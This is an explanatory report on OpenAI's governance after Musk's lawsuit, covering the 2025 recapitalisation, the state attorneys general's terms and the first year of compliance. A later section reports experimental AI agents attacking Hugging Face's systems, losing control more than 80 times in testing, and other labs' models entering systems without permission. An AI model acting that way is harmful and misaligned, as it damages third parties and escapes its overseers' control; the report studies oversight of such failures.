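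Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on such an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, but in its separate trade-secrets suit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle on appeal because the date his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

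### Donors as enforcers

The case did give donors a federal judge's ruling that they may sue to enforce the terms of a gift, even one made through an intermediary, and that a charity cannot avoid California's rules just by incorporating in Delaware. The suit also brought out documents that the public would probably not have seen otherwise. It may have put some pressure on OpenAI during 2025, if Dorff was right about the directors' fear of liability, but the attorneys general were pressing OpenAI at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate.

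But very few donors could do what Musk did. He had given tens of millions of dollars, he had emails in which the founders answered his demands, and he could pay for years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. Someone who gave $500 with no conditions would have made a gift for general purposes, which creates no trust under the Restatement's rule. Even Musk could enforce only the terms of his own gift, so the public's wider interest came into the case only where it coincided with his.

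The timeline is a strong argument for earlier review. The nonprofit transferred its assets in 2019, Musk sued in 2024, and the verdict came in 2026. By then Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and any judge would have hesitated to break up the company. The outcome depended on what Musk had known and when, which has no bearing on whether OpenAI had used charitable assets properly. An official reviewing the plan in early 2019 could have asked for a valuation or a lower cap while the charity still had its staff and its code.

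It is less clear that the official would have said no. OpenAI was then a research laboratory without a major commercial product, and its nonprofit was to keep control. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz defended the design years later. Some of the most questionable terms, such as the 20% yearly increase in Microsoft's limit, came after 2019, so a single review that year would have missed them. To catch them, the official would also have needed a right to hear about later changes.

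California also had more time to sue than Musk did. Its Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable assets. The 2019 transfer was a little over seven years old when the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

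## OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation and the attorneys general

While Musk was suing, the attorneys general of Delaware and California were negotiating with OpenAI over its second reorganisation. By the time the recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and accepted about twenty conditions. The nonprofit had also given up its claim to all profit above the investors' cap, in exchange for 26% of the company.

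### The December 2024 plan

Fortune (2024) reported that Altman told his staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October, before OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would receive some of the shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

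OpenAI restructured mainly to raise money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but it now expected to need far more, from investors who wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That was true, but OpenAI had deliberately designed it that way and had told its investors that the mission came before profit.

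Charities may sell businesses for fair value, but OpenAI's nonprofit existed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and it was proposing to hand over the AGI work. The attorneys general therefore had to consider whether the nonprofit could give up control at all, as well as whether it would receive fair value in return.

### The campaign and the reversal

On 9 April 2025 a group of charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They asked him to block the plan, value the nonprofit's assets and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. The same month Not For Private Gain, whose members include former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general. More than 30 people signed the letter, including Nobel laureates and legal experts, according to Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*.

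Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over how AGI is developed was so important to the charity's purpose that giving it up would be *ultra vires* (beyond the charity's legal powers). If that was right, no price could have made the plan lawful. The letter also warned the attorneys general that the plan would weaken their ability to protect the public, because their authority comes from supervising charities and the charity would no longer run the business.

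On 5 May, OpenAI reversed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC (OpenAI, 2025). Its board had made the decision after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI also announced the end of the profit caps. Altman told reporters that the revised plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). If so, OpenAI had never needed to remove the nonprofit's control to raise money.

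Jennings's office says that she and Bonta prompted the reversal, and OpenAI largely agrees. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off Musk, who had offered to buy the nonprofit's assets in February. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to stop him. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites this report and notes that founders often use such rights to entrench themselves. The attorneys general probably mattered most, since both sides credit them, but a nonprofit that appoints every director also suits managers who fear a takeover.

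On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers answered the charities' petition with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), the company's fullest legal defence. They argued that the petitioners were attacking a conversion that OpenAI no longer planned. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a nonprofit that controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. They also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that those who did invest had done so on condition that it change.

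The letter also includes missing details about the 2019 transfer. According to the lawyers, the nonprofit's board had obtained an independent valuation of the assets it transferred and had received a capped stake of equal value in the new company. That answers part of the criticism of the transfer, although the letter gives no figures. The lawyers added that OpenAI had reported the change to Bonta's office, citing an annual registration filing from November 2020, about twenty months after OpenAI announced the new company.

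Critics thought the nonprofit's "control" under the May plan might mean very little. In a second letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain pointed out that a PBC, unlike the old for-profit company, does not have to put the mission first unless its certificate says so. Tyler Whitmer, one of the coalition's lawyers, said in the podcast episode *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that the plan would take the attorneys general "out of their oversight position" and replace them with shareholders. Rose Chan Loui, one of the scholars who had defended the 2019 design, saw more potential in the plan.

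### The negotiation

Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, handled the talks for the state with help from the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis. A spokesperson for Jennings said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his own investigation had lasted a year and a half.

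In September 2025 both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. They called safe deployment "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and promised to enforce it, in a letter quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a critical newsletter account of the deal. Complaints about a dangerous product normally fall under consumer law. The attorneys general could use charity law here only because a charity still controlled the product.

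OpenAI had leverage too. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment only as the restructuring went through. OpenAI executives had also told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, though Altman said he had assured Bonta it would not threaten to do so. Bonta evidently cared about this, since six of the nine introductory clauses in his agreement with OpenAI concern its ties to California, including jobs and tax revenue. Jobs and tax revenue have no bearing on whether a charity is using its assets properly, but an elected official has reason to think about them.

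Microsoft could also block the deal, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) describes OpenAI's negotiations with it as painful. Fortune reports that Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI, rather than the nonprofit's board deciding, as before.

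OpenAI gave California notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day.

### What OpenAI promised California

The parties to the 28-paragraph memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so the state would have to enforce most of the terms on the PBC through the nonprofit that controls it. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's for-profit operating company signed for the nonprofit.

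**Appointing directors (paragraphs 2 and 7).** The nonprofit holds a special class of PBC shares, called Class N, that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of shares that can vote on directors, or weaken the rights attached to Class N.

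Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC's certificate also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that investors could use this power to remove directors they think take the mission too seriously. But the nonprofit held 26% of the shares at closing. If every share counts equally and the nonprofit opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, which could not happen without Microsoft. If a director were removed, the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

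A bigger weakness is that these rights last only "so long as" the nonprofit holds its Class N shares. The memorandum does not forbid the nonprofit from giving up those shares, and leaves that decision to its board. The directors would still owe fiduciary duties to the charity, so the state could sue if they gave up control carelessly.

**Safety decisions (paragraph 8).** On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate. This is the memorandum's most important concession because it removes the PBC's usual balancing test from the decisions where investors' interests could do the most harm. It also partly answers the coalition's complaint about the May plan.

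The rule expressly covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the memorandum does not otherwise define a safety or security issue. Stopping the release of a dangerous model is clearly one. It is much less clear whether the rule covers lobbying against a safety law, or using computing power for products instead of safety research. The directors themselves make the initial decision about whether an issue falls under the rule.

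**The Safety and Security Committee (paragraphs 9 to 11).** The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, and can attend all the PBC's board meetings. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

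Outsiders can't tell how far that right extends, because OpenAI has not published the resolution that gives the committee its powers. The nonprofit's board passed the resolution on 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it and otherwise refers to "current practice". The state knows more than the public, because the attorney general must receive the new contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

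**Overlapping boards (paragraphs 14 and 15).** At closing, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the nonprofit's directors used its power to dismiss PBC directors, they would therefore mostly be dismissing themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". Paragraph 14 required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, which would still leave a large majority on both boards.

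Most of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups on three directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. If those three and Altman don't count as independent, only four of the PBC's eight directors at closing were independent, one short of a majority. Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

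**Oversight by the state (paragraphs 18 to 20).** Members of the nonprofit's strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period.

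The state can hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The arrangement doesn't cover safety, so California would have to pay for any specialists Bonta wanted to examine whether the committee had reviewed a model properly. The 21 days' notice is also very little time to assess a sale of one of the world's most valuable companies. It gives an attorney general no veto, so one who disliked a proposed change would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a judge to stop it.

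**Enforcement (paragraphs 22 and 24).** In return, the attorney general "shall not object" to the recapitalisation. This promise holds only if OpenAI gave him accurate information and left out no material facts. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and gives the state no right to reverse the deal. The state could still ask the court to order compliance or bring an ordinary charity case. Its strongest threat had been to block the recapitalisation, and it lost most of that leverage when the deal closed. However, the memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI can't terminate it without the state's consent, so Bonta's successors can enforce it too.

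### Delaware's statement

Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found Delaware equivalents for all but two of California's substantive terms. The exceptions are the terms on keeping both headquarters in California and on the charitable assets held there. Delaware also requires the 21-day notice, but not for moving headquarters.

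The two documents differ more in form. California's is an agreement signed by both sides. Delaware's is a statement by the attorney general that she does not object, and she obtained the commitments as a condition of issuing it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, and the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair deal in both money and access to technology. Having two enforcers is useful because OpenAI would have to satisfy both offices before it could relax the terms. Jennings told the Financial Times two days later that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

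### What the charity gave up

Early in 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, but the stake it eventually received was worth about $130 billion. Obsolete attributes the increase to the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage share also grew. Not For Private Gain calculates that $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. Even 19% of the $500 billion valuation at closing would have been only $95 billion.

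Whether 26% was enough depends on what the nonprofit gave up for it. Under the old arrangement, investors and employees took the profits up to a total cap, and the nonprofit took everything above it. If the total cap was C and the company turns out to be worth V, the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was less than C. Under the new arrangement it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C ÷ 0.74, which is about 1.35C.

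| Company's value | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5C | 0 | 0.13C |
| C | 0 | 0.26C |
| 1.35C | 0.35C | 0.35C |
| 2C | C | 0.52C |
| 5C | 4C | 1.3C |
| 10C | 9C | 2.6C |

The recapitalisation leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes a moderate success, but worse off if it becomes an enormous one. If the company ends up worth ten times the cap, the nonprofit gets less than a third of what it would have had under the old structure.

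OpenAI has not published C, but according to testimony in Musk's case, the cap was "north of $250 billion". If it was exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit's old claim and new stake would have been worth the same at an OpenAI valuation of about $338 billion, well below the company's value in October 2025. At a valuation of $500 billion, the old claim would have been worth $250 billion and the new stake $130 billion. But the cap was probably higher by October 2025, because one of Microsoft's limits was growing by 20% a year and new investors had joined. If C had reached $1 trillion, the nonprofit would be better off with the new stake unless OpenAI's value passed about $1.35 trillion.

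The table also treats the company's future value as known, which favours the new arrangement. If OpenAI has a one in ten chance of being worth 10C and will otherwise be worth nothing, it is worth C on average, and the table suggests that the old claim would then be worthless. But the old claim would have a one in ten chance of paying 9C, so it would be worth 0.9C on average, more than three times the 0.26C that the new stake is worth. Greater uncertainty made the old claim more valuable, and OpenAI's future was very uncertain.

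This simple sum leaves out several things:

- **The warrant.** The nonprofit gets additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. From the valuation at closing, that means a company worth at least $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get.
- **Dilution.** When OpenAI sells new shares, the nonprofit's percentage shrinks. Not For Private Gain estimates that it had fallen to about 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, though the stake was then worth about $190 billion.
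- **The earlier stake.** The nonprofit already had a small capped share of the profits, which a 2023 press report put at about 2%. This makes the old arrangement slightly better than the table suggests.
- **Control.** A controlling stake usually sells for more than its share of the profits. The nonprofit gave up some of its control without any published payment for it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interest in a company worth well over $500 billion and received 26% for it. That is true only if one expects OpenAI to far exceed its profit cap, but OpenAI itself had used such outcomes to justify the cap. Brockman wrote in 2019 that success could create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". Obsolete uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek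 to consider a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit's 26% would be worth about $8 trillion. Under the old arrangement, even with a cap of $1 trillion, it would have received nearly $30 trillion.

Altman justified removing the caps by saying that they made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors. But if competition keeps OpenAI's profits down, the caps would rarely apply and would cost investors little. Investors' insistence on removing them suggests that they thought OpenAI might reach them. This can't have been their only reason, because ordinary shares are also simpler to sell, to give to employees and to list on a stock market.

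One clear advantage of the new stake is that the nonprofit can use it sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced that the nonprofit would first commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

The warrant might also affect the nonprofit's judgement. Not For Private Gain warns that it rewards speed, because a safety committee that delays releases might cost its own charity a lot of money. The danger seems smaller than the paper suggests, since the payment depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and a delay of a few months in 2026 would matter little by 2040. The 26% stake creates a similar conflict immediately, because the nonprofit's wealth now depends on the company's value.

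Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether the exchange was fair. The nonprofit had its own financial advisers and Moelis advised Delaware, but neither attorney general's announcement includes a valuation. In paragraph 22, California lists the deal's fairness to the nonprofit among the matters for which it relied on OpenAI.

### How the deal compares with the old structure

Not For Private Gain compared the completed deal with both the old structure and the December plan. Its main findings were:

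| | Before the deal | December 2024 plan | Completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Approves safety decisions; appoints directors |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | None | The nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
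| Promise to help a safer rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

The coalition called the completed deal "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The deal gives the mission less priority, the nonprofit less control and the attorneys general less oversight than the old structure did, but more of each than the December plan would have. It keeps the old promise to help a safer rival, but the nonprofit loses its right to govern AGI, as it would have under the December plan.

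In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use. But the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate, where, as the coalition notes, it would have to be to bind the PBC legally.

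The effect on public oversight is harder to judge. The attorneys general supervise a charity that now controls less of the business, so their authority is narrower. But they now have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask questions, whereas before 2024 they had broad powers over OpenAI but showed little sign of using them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because the nonprofit's directors still owe the mission a duty that the states can enforce.

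Gad Weiss, a law fellow at New York University, made the best case for the restructuring on a Lawfare podcast. He argued that if a new structure lets OpenAI attract money and staff on better terms, the company might build AGI it could not otherwise have built, and society could benefit. This argument holds only if OpenAI would build AGI more safely than its competitors. The charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which does not require OpenAI to build it first.

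Scholars of charity law, paid as experts by both sides, disagreed at Musk's trial about how the nonprofit had been treated. Local News Matters reports that David Schizer, for Musk, thought OpenAI's governance departed from normal nonprofit practice. John Coates of Harvard Law School, for OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer also testifying for OpenAI, had found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of those he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. One of his examples was the trust that runs a school in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company. That comparison is limited because the school doesn't depend on how Hershey makes chocolate, while OpenAI's charity exists to influence how its business builds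 AI.

The nonprofit's tax status also affects how soon the public benefits from its new wealth. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. A private foundation generally has to spend about 5% of its assets each year, or about $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion. A public charity has no such minimum, so the OpenAI Foundation's board can largely decide how quickly to spend.

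In April 2026 OpenAI told the judge in Musk's case that both attorneys general had approved the recapitalisation, and gave this as a reason not to undo it. "Approved" is too strong, because California only agreed not to object, and did so relying on what OpenAI had told it. Paragraph 23 of the memorandum provides that its terms do not determine either party's rights in other litigation. Bonta also reserved all his rights in paragraph 28, so the memorandum does not stop California from suing over the 2019 transfer.

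## The first year of the OpenAI agreements

Advocacy groups did most of the public checking of OpenAI's promises in the year after October 2025. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five, including the promise to publish its Charter. It marked another eight "presumed compliant", meaning little more than that it had seen no sign of a breach. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three and was only partly keeping one, and it could not yet judge the other three. The attorneys general may know more, because OpenAI's leaders must be available to meet them regularly, but nothing about those meetings was public.

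### The second nonprofit-only director

OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who, like Zico Kolter, sat only on the nonprofit's board. In July it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the PBC's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer.

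Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He will keep advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models, but will stay out of all its model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. His recusal protects the government from a conflict of interest but deprives it of his help with the work he knows best.

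In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. When some readers asked in the comments about his ties to the company, he replied that he held no OpenAI shares but had signed its standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage it.

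The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces the wording, which requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the PBC's board. Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum instead refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. Read literally, the paragraph required OpenAI to take an existing director off the PBC's board. It would be strange for the state to insist on this, since a newcomer is likely to be at least as independent as someone who has just left that board.

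Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment from October 2026, accepts that OpenAI met this term, though it calls the appointment the "bare minimum". EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, probably wrote it. The Report Card presents a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says the coalition sent him one that month.

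Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so they can outvote Kolter and Christiano on anything that goes to the full board. Christiano may have more influence on the committee, which can itself halt a model's release.

### The annual report and the mission

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. OpenAI had published none by early September 2026, and Not For Private Gain thought the first was due around the end of October. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. The paragraph doesn't specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could probably comply with a few pages about its products and grants. The coalition wanted much more, including the wording of the committee's approval right and a list of the directors OpenAI counts as independent.

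The Report Card also alleges that OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring, which is only partly right. Charities have to describe their mission on their yearly tax return, and Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its description six times in nine returns and removed the last reference to safety in the latest return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, points out that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. But the nonprofit's directors are bound by the mission in its certificate of incorporation, which paragraph 3 of the memorandum kept unchanged through the recapitalisation. Not For Private Gain found no public change to that mission since.

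### How the safety committee works

The best evidence about the Safety and Security Committee is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. He also said OpenAI had not pushed back. So the committee does use its power, and OpenAI has gone along with it at least some of the time. But the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. It already had its powers in September 2024, so either request could have come before the agreements.

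The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. It has also been slow to make grants. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half of one per cent of its roughly $190 billion stake.

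OpenAI sees the nonprofit's job differently. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This division makes sense for research, because the PBC has the models and the specialists. But it works badly for oversight, because a committee that has to rely on the PBC's staff will mostly learn what those staff decide to tell it.

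The nonprofit could fix this. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The Report Card overstates this term when it claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The nonprofit is entitled to the help, but most of the directors who would have to demand it are also directors of the PBC.

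### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

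The incident tested the oversight arrangements because OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the dates, largely from OpenAI's account. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

These were decisions about safety and security, on which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. But employees made them, so the rule has little direct effect unless someone takes a problem to the board or the committee. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, which seems a fair question to raise, but noncompliance would be hard to prove. The known facts show poor monitoring, but not whether anyone kept the tests going for profit.

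Little is known about what the committee did. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened in the tests. But all the interventions Kolter described concerned models being prepared for release. In a comment on Christiano's statement, one reader wrote that most of the danger comes from training and internal use. A committee that acts only at the release stage would miss both.

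OpenAI made several changes of its own. In August it paused some of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could move the work to more secure systems. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which it had not revised since April 2025 even though the framework calls for a review at least once a year. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors may well learn more than the committee can, but OpenAI brought them in voluntarily, and the memorandum does not oblige it to keep them.

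### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

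The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes a further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

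OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems without permission, which supports his point about the other laboratories, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

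The title page of Bonta's complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not charity law. Both statutes apply to any business, so he did not need OpenAI's charitable history to bring the case. In a charity case, he would probably have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties, which is difficult without knowing what OpenAI told them. Unfair competition law also provides for fines, which the memorandum does not.

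The fines might be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 80 violations by two defendants would cost $400,000. A judge might count violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled, and reach a much larger figure. Bonta is also asking for orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more. Because the Foundation is a defendant, any money it had to pay would come from the charitable assets that Bonta supervises.

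The dispute over documents also suggests that the memorandum's information terms are weak. OpenAI must give Bonta's office timely information about its operations for their regular meetings. If that had worked well, he probably would not have needed a subpoena to find out how often OpenAI lost control of its agents.

Other states have acted too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face incident. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI's treatment of its users and their data in June, before the incident. At least eight states have sued over harm they blame on ChatGPT. All of these actions concern OpenAI's products and conduct, so states could have taken them against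 a company that had never been a charity.

### What the states can spend on oversight

It is hard to say how many lawyers the states have for supervising charities. California's office already could not police every charity alone, and the OpenAI memorandum added regular meetings and documents to its work. The November 2026 complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, so his office can put a sizeable team on one case. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among them.

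The nonprofit pays California's costs, including administrative ones, only when the state reviews a transaction that requires 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain reported no known transaction of this kind as of September 2026. If there was none, California could not have charged OpenAI anything under this term and had to pay for its own meetings and investigation during the year when it had the most to investigate.

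### Directors' outside interests

Musk's lawsuit revealed documents about the business interests of OpenAI's leaders. According to the Report Card, which cites court filings and press reports, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of this is in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo also held shares in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum.

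None of this proves wrongdoing. A company can generally trade with a director's other business if the director discloses the interest and colleagues with no stake approve fair terms. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed these steps, because it has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Paragraph 16 of the memorandum requires a "robust" policy and three PBC committees (for audit and risk, pay, and nominations) made up only of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees exist.

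The memorandum also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Altman is the only one who works for the company, so on the narrowest definition eight of the nine qualify. Not For Private Gain counts five others with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
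- Vélez runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer.
- Vince runs the bank BNY, also a customer.

If all these ties count, only three of the nine directors are independent, down from four of eight when the recapitalisation closed. Counting them all is probably too strict. A bank's chief executive has little reason to want a dangerous model released early just because the bank buys OpenAI's software. A large personal shareholding in an OpenAI supplier is a much stronger tie. But the PBC's board decides which directors are independent, so six of its nine members would be ruling on their own ties.

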